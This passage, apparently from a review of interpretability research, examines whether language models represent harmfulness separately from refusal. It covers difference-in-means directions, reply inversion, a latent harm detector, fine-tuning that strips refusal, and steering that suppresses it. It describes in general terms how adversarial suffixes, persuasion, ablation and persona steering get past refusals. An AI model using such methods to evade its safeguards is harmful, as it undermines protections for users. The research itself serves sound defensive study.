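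| Mismatched group | Token represents only harm | Token represents only refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | near refused harmful requests | near answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | near answered harmless requests | near refused harmful requests |

At a token that represented both equally strongly, both groups would lie about halfway between the matched ones.

The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The models refuse almost everything in both, so the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, whose 44 categories include some that models often answer. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money or to suggest an easy way to "sever" one's employment with a company. The answered harmless requests came from Alpaca and the rest of XSTest.

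At each layer and token, the researchers averaged the activations of each matched group to find its centre. They then scored the activation x of every mismatched request:

s = cos(x, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, centre of answered harmless requests)

A positive score means that the activation is more like those of refused harmful requests. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the models answered tended to score positive and harmless requests that they refused tended to score negative, so the sign of the score generally matched whether the request was harmful. At the post-instruction token, the signs reversed for both groups, as expected if refusal determines the score there.

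Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens, from two tokens before the end of the request to the end of the template. With scores averaged over layers 9 to 20, the instruction token was the only position where both mismatched groups lay on the side matching their harmfulness in all three models.

The refused harmless requests are better evidence than the answered harmful ones that the instruction token represents harm. For that token, the answered harmful requests came largely from prompts without the closing template tokens, where the model refuses less often. An activation can't depend on later tokens, so it is the same with or without the template. The model might refuse many of these requests in normal use, so a signal that predicts refusal would also place them near the refused harmful requests. The refused harmless requests avoid this problem because the model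 refuses them with its full template, yet their activations at the instruction token resemble those of requests it answers.

The end of the template may not represent only refusal. In Gemma-2 9B, Joad and colleagues computed an over-refusal direction from harmless requests alone, by subtracting the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused ones. Near the end of the template, its cosine with the usual direction, computed from refused harmful and answered harmless requests, was only about 0.10. If activations there mainly reflected whether the model is about to refuse, the two directions should be similar. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because over-refusal directions from separate samples had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results may not directly conflict, but refusals of harmless requests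 may differ internally from refusals of harmful ones.

### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues define two directions at each layer, both by difference-in-means:

- harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests, at the instruction token;
- refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for answered requests, at the post-instruction token.

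Both directions are differences between average activations on harmful requests, mainly ones that the model refuses, and harmless requests that it answers. They differ mainly in the token at which the activations are read. The averages exclude the mismatched groups, so the case for calling one direction "harmfulness" depends on the earlier clustering result. If activations at the instruction token encode harm but little or no refusal, the difference between the averages there mostly reflects harm, even though the prompts confound harm with refusal.

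Adding either direction at every token of a harmless request can make a model refuse it. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction had its largest effect at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of harmless requests. With the refusal direction, the rate reached 100% at layer 11. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The researchers suggest that models use harmfulness as an input to the decision to refuse, but that it is sometimes not enough by itself to cause a refusal.

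The average cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1 in Llama-2, an angle of 84 degrees. This is well above chance for random vectors, but the directions are still nearly orthogonal. For comparison, activations from new requests that the model refuses have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those from requests it answers average −0.14. The comparison is imperfect because these figures measure the similarity between an activation and a direction, not between two directions. The similarity between the two directions also varies by model and layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives 0.16 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

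Directions with low cosine similarity can still contribute to the same later signal, as in the toy network that refuses when its two entries add up to more than 4. The two directions here also come from different tokens, and a model could represent one concept differently at a content word than at a template marker. Both directions cause refusals, which suggests that they might represent the same concept.

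### Reply inversion

To separate the directions by their effects, Zhao and colleagues used a task they call reply inversion, in which recognizing harm and refusing call for different words. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. The model should therefore answer a harmful request with an agreeable word and a harmless one with a word that resembles a refusal.

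Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make a cake. When asked whether this could cause harm, the unmodified model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", as if the model now represented baking a cake as harmful, but the reply stays "No" when the refusal direction is added instead.

In the toy network that adds its entries, the two directions could not have opposite effects on the answer, because adding either one raises the same total and later layers receive only that total. The result therefore rules out the possibility, left open by the low cosine, that the harmfulness and refusal directions are interchangeable ways of raising a single refusal signal.

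Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request can make the model refuse, and adding it before the question about harm makes the model say "Certainly". A change in how harmful the request seems to the model would explain both effects, while a preference for certain opening words would not. These results are the strongest evidence for a separate representation of harmfulness.

For harmful requests, the unmodified model replies "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes this reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction does not.

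The refusal direction's effect on the model's judgement of harm is less clear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction carries shallow refusal signals and generally leaves that judgement unchanged, because the answer about the cake stays "No". But the direction also pushes the model towards "No" directly. Adding it to a harmful request can produce "No", and subtracting it from a harmless one tends to produce "Certainly". If adding the direction made the cake seem slightly more harmful while also pushing the model strongly towards "No", the reply would still be "No" and the test would miss the change in judgement. Reply inversion therefore shows that the two directions differ, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on perceived harm.

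The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. Adding the refusal direction there had almost no effect in Qwen2, so they added it to every token of the prompt, including the template. This difference in placement could explain some of the contrast in the main experiment. However, even when both directions are added to the same tokens, the harmfulness direction changes the answer while the refusal direction hardly does.

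The pattern held in Qwen2 for two other wordings of the question, and in Llama-3 for a wording chosen for that model. The wording mattered because these fairly small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question. In both models, the direction taken from the instruction token changed the answers more than directions taken from other tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* later replicated the result in Qwen2.5 14B but failed to do so in Llama-3.1 8B.

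When Zhao and colleagues posted their results on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, the direction does not cause refusal here, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal, and which words those are depends on the context. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept, or whether refusing, for a model, amounts to producing such words. Without the instruction to reply "Certainly" or "No", they expected some replies to decline to answer and others to say something like "No".

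### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness score and a refusal score for each request, which they describe as the model's "beliefs". For the harmfulness score, they took the activation at the instruction token and subtracted its cosine similarity to the centre of the harmless requests from its cosine similarity to the centre of the harmful ones, then averaged the result over all layers. They calculated the refusal score the same way at the post-instruction token, with refused and answered requests in place of harmful and harmless ones.

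In Llama-2, the two scores were fairly closely correlated across refused harmful and answered harmless requests. The mismatched requests did not follow this pattern. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, which means Llama-2 still represented them as harmless. This fits an older explanation of over-refusal, that superficial features such as a violent verb can trigger a refusal directly. Many of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered kept a positive harmfulness score.

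Adversarial prompts that got past refusal usually had negative refusal scores, but their harmfulness scores varied. Some stayed high, which suggests that the prompt suppressed refusal without making the request seem harmless to the model. Prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero as well. This helps explain why Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that an adversarial suffix made activations less similar to the refusal direction. They measured activations at the end of the prompt, where harmful requests that the model is about to answer may look like harmless ones because the model answers both.

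The researchers also tested whether training models to stop refusing changes their harmfulness scores. They fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmfulness scores of those new requests hardly changed, however many examples the training used. This training therefore seems to change how the models respond to a harmful request much more than how they represent it. The result covers one narrow form of fine-tuning, and more extensive training might change both.

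A second measurement after fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the idea that one token represents harmfulness and the other refusal. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered and harmless requests that it answered, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the post-instruction token. Because the model refuses neither group, this difference should contain no refusal component if the token only represents whether the model is about to refuse. But adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests caused refusals at a high rate, which was only slightly lower after training on more examples. Either the post-instruction token also represents harm, or the fine-tuned model keeps a refusal signal there that has become too weak to cause a refusal by itself.

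### Latent Guard

If a model represents harm even when it fails to refuse, developers could use that representation to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that labels a request harmful when its harmfulness score is positive and harmless when it is negative. Computing the two centres takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The detector needs no second model because it uses activations that the chat model computes before replying.

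They compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly. The first three columns of results are for adversarial prompts that the model had failed to refuse.

| Chat model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Refused harmless | Answered harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
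| Llama-2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did much better on persuasion prompts and on harmless requests that the models had refused. It did worse on adversarial suffixes in Llama-3, and on answered harmful requests and adversarial templates in Qwen2. The gap for templates was 38 percentage points.

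The last two columns contain only requests that the model wrongly refused or wrongly answered, so they also measure how often its representation of harmfulness disagrees with its decision to refuse. Latent Guard classified between 78.5% and 100% of the refused harmless requests as harmless, so over-refusal usually does not mean that the model represents the request as harmful. Among the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered, 93.9% had a positive harmfulness score, which suggests that it usually represented them as harmful but answered anyway. The figures for Llama-3 and Qwen2 were only 59.3% and 54.6%. These two models may have answered the remaining requests because they failed to represent them as harmful at the instruction token.

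Latent Guard was less reliable on text unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92.6% of the safe messages and 47.2% of the unsafe ones. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard (80.1% and 34.0%) and the Llama-3 version (83.5% and 31.7%) did worse on both. The Llama-2 version labelled most messages harmful, so it correctly classified 72.7% of the unsafe messages but only 35.3% of the safe ones.

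It also did poorly on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, whose entries are mostly not clear instructions. The Qwen2 version detected 39.5% of the hateful texts, compared with 74.7% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a few examples from the same category to the harmful centre raised its rate to 91.9%. The published rates for this dataset cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether the extra examples also caused more false alarms.

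Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to the small and narrow set of examples, and note that Llama Guard 3 was trained on a large dataset covering many kinds of harm. But a general representation of harm, estimated from 200 requests, should transfer to hateful posts better than this one did, so the harmfulness direction may partly capture what distinguishes one collection of harmful instructions from ordinary instructions.

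### Harmfulness by risk category

A further experiment suggests that transfer may also be poor because there is no single harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of CatQA, a set of harmful questions labelled by type of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. Refusal directions were also more alike than harmfulness directions across the other categories.

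To test whether these differences matter, the researchers used reply inversion on requests from the hate, harassment and violence category. They subtracted each category's harmfulness direction in turn, at whichever layer worked best, and counted how often the model said "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm. The model said "No" every time with the direction from the same category or the one for adult content. It did so only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and only 52% with the average of all the categories' directions.

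Harmfulness directions were more similar across categories in Llama-2 than in Llama-3 or Qwen2. The researchers suggest that this is why the Llama-2 version of Latent Guard transferred better to the moderation dataset, where it detected 81.5% of the hateful texts without any added examples. They propose that more capable models may distinguish more finely between kinds of harm.

The directions might also differ between categories because of subject, since each category's harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in subject as well as in harm. The instruction token is part of the request, so its activation may carry more information about the subject than a template token's activation does. Requests about political campaigning and violence could then give different directions even if the model represented harm identically in both. Comparing each category's harmful requests with harmless requests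 on the same subject would help separate the two explanations.

The high similarity between refusal directions is consistent with the lower cosines that Joad and colleagues found between broader kinds of refusal, such as refusals of harmful and of unclear requests, because the CatQA categories are all kinds of harm. Joad and colleagues also found high cosines, from 0.73 to 0.92, between their directions for hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice.

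Joad and colleagues measured all their directions near the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues say that refusal dominates. The directions still differed greatly depending on the reason for refusing, so the activations there probably also represent why the model is refusing, at least in broad terms such as harm or missing information.

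## Tests of the separation between harmfulness and refusal

Later work has tested each part of Zhao and colleagues' case for separate representations: the low cosine, reply inversion, and the requests where harmfulness and refusal don't match. The most detailed tests are in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a September 2026 preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson. It has a public pre-registration but only one author and no peer review.

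### Chance levels for cosines

A cosine should be judged as low or high by comparing it with the cosine between unrelated directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues' cosine of about 0.1 in Llama-2 is six times as large, so the two directions overlap more than chance would explain. Similarly, Du and Hu found that the cosines between their direction for recognising impossible questions and the safety-refusal direction were 2 to 13 times the random baseline, so they describe the two as neither aligned nor unrelated.

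This calculation assumes that a direction could point anywhere in the space. But activations vary much more along some axes than others, and directions computed from them tend to lie along the axes with the most variation. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular, uncorrelated axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

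Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The activations vary along three axes, but they count as two dimensions because the first axis has two-thirds of the variance. Three equal variances would give 3.

The participation ratio also determines the chance level for cosines. The dot product of two independent random vectors with these variances has a typical size of √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), and the product of their lengths is roughly λ₁ + λ₂ + …. Dividing the first by the second gives a typical cosine of 1/√(participation ratio).

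Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio at the decision token, the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins. The ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS 20B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1 8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. At tokens in the text, it was above 33 in the three models with published figures. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each dimension's values across prompts, which preserves the variances but destroys the correlations between dimensions. The real ratios were a few per cent of the shuffled ones, so the small number of prompts doesn't explain the low values.

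In 15 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.26, and about 29% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 would then be no evidence that two directions overlap or that the model actively keeps them apart. Reblitz-Richardson claims that OLMo-3 actively keeps a different pair of directions apart, one for refusal and one for moral judgment (approving or disapproving of an action). Their cosine at the decision token was also 0.10, while 95% of comparable random pairs had cosines below 0.41, but a value this low would be unremarkable in 15 dimensions.

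Fifteen dimensions may be too few for estimating the refusal direction's chance cosine with another direction, however. In OLMo-3, activations vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of random directions drawn to match the activations' variances. The refusal direction therefore lies mostly outside the few dimensions that dominate the participation ratio, and its chance cosine should be smaller than 0.26. The appropriate chance level is between 0.016 and 0.26, so it is unclear whether a cosine of 0.1 is above chance.

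A low cosine also doesn't rule out a causal connection. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the moral-judgment direction at one layer of OLMo-3, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%. Ablating any of five random directions left it at 62%. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) at first interpreted a low cosine between harm and refusal as a sign of separate features, but withdrew the claim after an experiment that varied harmfulness and alarming wording independently.

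### Directions taken from different tokens

The token positions are a more serious problem for the cosine argument. Zhao and colleagues used largely the same kinds of requests for both directions, but read one at the end of the request and the other at the end of the template. If activations at the first position varied only in their first ten entries, and activations at the second only in the next ten, every direction from one position would be at right angles to every direction from the other, even when both represented the same concept.

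In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later token, but 0.977 when both came from the instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson considers the high value close to tautological because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. But Zhao and colleagues' directions also come from overlapping sets, and their cosine was still low. Changing the token may therefore be enough to make two nearly identical directions nearly orthogonal, even when the prompts are similar. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.977 comes from activations rescaled to give every dimension the same variance.

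*HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers computed harmfulness and refusal directions for Llama-3.1 8B at the usual two prompt tokens, and again from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly orthogonal. Directions for the same concept can therefore stay similar even when they are computed at different tokens.

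The low cosine within the reply is harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues define the harmfulness direction there as the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction as the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. The average for harmful replies is added in the first and subtracted in the second. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 even with no special relationship between harm and refusal, so a value near zero doesn't show that the directions are unrelated.

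In Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine between the prompt directions also depends on the layer, peaking around layer 12 of 32 and dropping between layers 20 and 28. At layer 12, all four directions lie close to a single axis. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction for Llama-3 8B also came from layer 12, and Zhao and colleagues' two directions had their largest steering effects in that model at layers 9 and 11. So the directions seem to be most alike near the layers where they most influence refusal, although Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 may differ. Layer 27 is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded as too close to the output words. The separation in late layers may partly reflect the difference between representing the request and choosing the first word of the reply.

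Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, report a different pattern in Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They call the harmfulness direction the recognition axis and the refusal direction the execution axis. The cosine similarity between the two was about −0.9 in early layers and close to the random baseline in deep ones. They interpret this as a shift from a reflex, in which recognition and execution oppose each other, to independence.

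The negative values could come from how Wu and colleagues compute the axes. They compare normal runs with runs in which they disable the attention heads that contribute most to refusal. Let D be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in normal runs, and D₀ the same difference with those heads disabled. The recognition axis is approximately D₀ and the execution axis approximately D − D₀. If disabling the heads made the difference 10% longer without changing its direction, D − D₀ would point exactly opposite to D₀, and the cosine between the axes would be −1. This calculation is only approximate because Wu and colleagues fit both axes with linear probes, but a strongly negative cosine need not mean that recognising harm opposes refusing.

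Comparing models before and after safety training avoids the problem of different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the decision token in both the base and chat versions of OLMo-3. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile for matched random directions. Directions for moral content changed much less over all of post-training, with a cosine of 0.757 between the versions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that safety training mostly creates the refusal direction rather than reusing one from the base model.

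Information about harm doesn't depend on that training. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) linearly separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models from four families, including base models and models edited to stop refusing. Together with the OLMo-3 result, this is evidence that a representation of harm can exist without refusal. However, a base model has had no chat training, so its decision token may carry less information about the request, which would also lower the cosine between the two versions.

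### Repeating reply inversion

Reply inversion is better evidence than cosine similarity that harmfulness and refusal are separate, because it tests how each direction changes the model's answer when asked whether a request could cause harm.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment with the harmfulness direction on newer models. Adding this direction reversed 33% of the judgments in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in a first test. In a second test, which used a random direction of equal length as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the judgments and pushed replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

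The Qwen result also depended on the strength of the intervention. An earlier attempt with the raw difference-in-means vector found nothing, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's magnitude. The failure in Llama could have the same cause, so it doesn't show that Llama lacks a harmfulness direction, but it does weaken the claim that reply inversion works across model families. The replication also covers only part of the original argument, which depended on the contrast between the harmfulness and refusal directions, because these rates concern only the harmfulness direction.

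### What feeds into refusal

Harmfulness could be represented separately from refusal and still be its main cause. To test what contributes to refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. In such a pair, one user might want to embezzle an employer's money and the other to handle it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of the activation for one request with the corresponding part from the other, and measured how far this moved the projections onto the refusal and moral-judgment directions at the decision token.

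The main experiment limited the replacement to directions that separate moral from neutral text, using progressively larger sets of them. If refusal depends on the model's wider moral understanding, the effect on refusal should keep increasing as the set grows. The table shows the share of the full effect that each set reproduced in OLMo-3.

| Moral directions replaced | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
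|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions, but the effect on moral judgment kept growing. Replacing only the harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and replacing random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm rather than on broad moral content.

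The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication. With 16 directions, the 95% confidence interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the estimate for moral judgment. But when Reblitz-Richardson compared the two effects directly, using the main three-dimensional moral subspace, the difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. Settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The replication pairs alone showed the same tendency but were inconclusive.

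Even if the pattern holds, the single harmfulness direction accounts for only about a third of the effect on OLMo-3's refusal signal, and 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. Most of the effect is still unexplained, and could include other aspects of harm that a single direction misses or differences in wording between the paired requests.

The experiment also measures a projection rather than whether the model refuses. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, so there was little refusal to study. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at layer 16, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 requests, 33 changed from answered to refused and 17 changed the other way. Ablating the direction by editing the model's weights did eliminate refusals, so the direction is connected with refusal, but its projection at one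 layer does not reliably indicate whether the model will refuse.

Results differed in Llama-3.1 8B, where refusal seems to depend on broad moral content at layer 12. Replacing the moral directions at that layer reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgment. Replacing the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the refusal effect, a larger share than in OLMo-3. A separate ablation experiment also links refusal to moral judgment in Llama. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it.

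Qwen2.5 7B fell between the two. Sixteen moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harmfulness direction. Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 pairs, too few to tell whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as judgment does.

For GPT-OSS, the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that the harmfulness direction causes refusal. While the model reasons before answering, its refusal direction is closer to the harmfulness direction (cosine 0.49) than to the rest of the moral directions (0.13). The four models differ in family, size and training, so it is unclear why their results differ.

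### Recognising harm without refusing

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model should be able to represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation they use for each token. In its tests, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. Changing the computation at a single later layer could also turn a safe refusal into a harmful answer, though there were only six clear cases.

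A single signal with two thresholds could also explain the 62 prompts. Suppose a classifier labels a request harmful when its harmfulness score exceeds 0, but the model refuses only when the score exceeds 2. A request with a score of 1 would be labelled harmful, but the model would still answer it. Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama-2 are harder to explain this way. The model refused harmless requests with negative scores but answered many harmful requests with positive scores, and no single refusal threshold on the harmfulness score can produce both results.

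Chua and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. Among adversarial prompts that the model answered, one type had high harmfulness and low refusal projections, while another had the reverse. This suggests that the two projections can vary independently. But the model answered even the prompts with high refusal projections, so a strong refusal signal in the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal. The comparison also comes from layer 27, near the output.

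In models that reason before answering, recognition of harm can be separated in time from refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studies six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Linear probes detected harmfulness throughout the reasoning, while probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance. The MLP layers wrote strongly towards refusal mainly at the start of the final answer. Information about harm is therefore available well before the model expresses a refusal, although a model needs to keep track of what a request means whether or not it will refuse.

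Wu and colleagues tried to produce recognition without refusal by adding the recognition axis to the activations for 100 ambiguous prompts. They measured how often each model's replies showed a harmful interpretation of the prompt, then classified those replies.

| Model | Interpreted as harmful | Refused, as share of those | Negative content with a warning, as share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
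| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Wu and colleagues describe this as a causal separation between knowing and acting, but only Llama shows recognition without refusal here. In Mistral and Qwen, making a prompt seem harmful nearly always caused a refusal, as one would expect if recognition feeds directly into refusal.

A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that the model may have had nothing to refuse. Half of the ambiguous prompts asked for a narrative and the other half for instructions. In the published examples, the steered model wrote darker stories for the narrative prompts but responded defensively to the requests for instructions. A dark story doesn't necessarily break the model's rules, and Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that Llama did not refuse because the prompts did not technically violate its instructions.

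In a different condition, they first disabled the attention heads that contribute most to refusal. The refusal rate was then 0% however strongly they added the recognition axis. Disabling the heads would produce this result even if recognizing harm normally causes refusal through them. The result is therefore evidence that the heads matter for refusal, but not that recognition and refusal are independent in an unmodified model.

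The execution axis also had uneven effects across models. It can clearly cause refusals in Llama, but it doesn't reliably do so in Mistral or Qwen. When Wu and colleagues added it to 100 ordinary Alpaca requests, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. On another set of harmless requests, the rates were 64%, 6% and 28%, respectively.

These findings don't show a consistent difference between model families. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction caused many refusals in Llama-3 but far fewer in Qwen2, while Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The studies used different prompts, model versions and methods for finding the directions, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

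### Training the two directions together

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, strengthening the link between recognition and refusal might make its refusals more reliable. Chua and colleagues designed a training method, HARC, to do this. For harmful prompts, HARC penalises the model when the activation at the instruction token has too small a component along the harmfulness direction, or the activation at the post-instruction token has too small a component along the refusal direction. For harmless prompts, it penalises positive components along either direction. It also applies similar penalties to the reply and adds a term to keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

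The cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions increased in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5 7B). It was also higher in later layers but hardly changed in earlier ones. The share of adversarial prompts that succeeded fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, without an increase in over-refusal.

This shows that training can change the angle between the directions, so a low cosine in one model is not a fixed property of how language models represent harm. The increased similarity may not have caused the more reliable refusals, because the method also trains the model on explicit refusals, which could have improved its behaviour even if the directions had become no more similar.

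### Persona as another influence on refusal

Refusal can also depend on features other than perceived harm. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions that gave the model contrasting characters. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

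With the intervention, 56.2% of Llama's replies were degenerate (incoherent or otherwise broken) and 42.2% complied with the request. Some refusals may therefore have disappeared because the intervention damaged the model's output.

The persona and refusal directions had cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding the persona direction does not simply subtract the refusal direction. Zhong and Li argue that persona acts in late layers, after the model has computed a refusal signal. When they removed the persona direction at layer 20, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, and removing it at layer 24 restored the rate to only 49.8%.

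But they had added the persona direction at layer 20. Removing it at the same layer cancels the addition, so a return to normal refusal is unsurprising. Removing it at layer 18 cannot work because the addition comes later. The pattern across layers therefore reflects where they intervened more than where persona normally affects refusal.

The comparison at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The persona signal therefore still affects refusal two layers after it is added, mainly through the same direction.

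Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction together with the persona direction. Llama's refusal rate was only 2.6% when they added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona intervention, but 65.5% when they added it at layers 22 and 24. This fits their view that persona can block a refusal signal from earlier layers. Two automated judges disagreed sharply about the replies in the layer 14 condition. Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.1% unsafe, while the StrongREJECT judge counted only 0.8% as successful harmful answers.

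Persona therefore influences whether the user sees a refusal, even if it acts after the model has begun to represent refusal. However, the compliant persona may not be a wholly separate influence. Its direction could partly represent willingness to answer, because the questions used to find it included requests for information without warnings. Measuring the harmfulness direction during persona steering would show whether the model still represents the requests as harmful when it stops refusing them.

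## Why the count of dimensions depends on the question asked

Researchers have counted from one to about fifteen dimensions for refusal. Most of these counts don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions. The table separates five questions that researchers have discussed as "dimensionality".

| Question | Figure found for refusal |
|---|---|
| How many directions are enough to control refusal? | One for harmful requests, in the two models that Wang and colleagues tested |
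| How many directions can each control it alone? | Cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, though some directions in the larger cones hardly work |
| How many directions work independently of each other? | Several, according to Wollschläger and colleagues, each tending to be weaker than the one before |
| How many dimensions do the activations vary along? | Between 8.6 and 14.7 just before the reply, in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson measured |
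| How many inputs affect the decision? | About three of the 16 moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson replaced in OLMo-3, with most of the effect lying outside all 16 |

Even for one model, almost every question about refusal can have a different dimension count as its answer. A hypothetical model has a residual stream with ten entries and refuses when the first two add up to more than 3.5. An early layer sets both entries to 3 if a request shows at least two of three warning signs: a dangerous subject, a demand for instructions, and a stated wish to hurt someone. Otherwise both stay at 0. The other eight entries record what the request is about.

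One direction is enough to control this model. Ablating either of the first two entries leaves a total of 3, which is too low for a refusal, so the two form a two-dimensional cone. They are also independent, because ablating one leaves the other unchanged at 3. Three inputs affect the decision. If half of the requests are harmful, and each of the other eight entries varies as much as the first two do together, the participation ratio is 9, with the first two counting as one dimension because they always rise and fall together.

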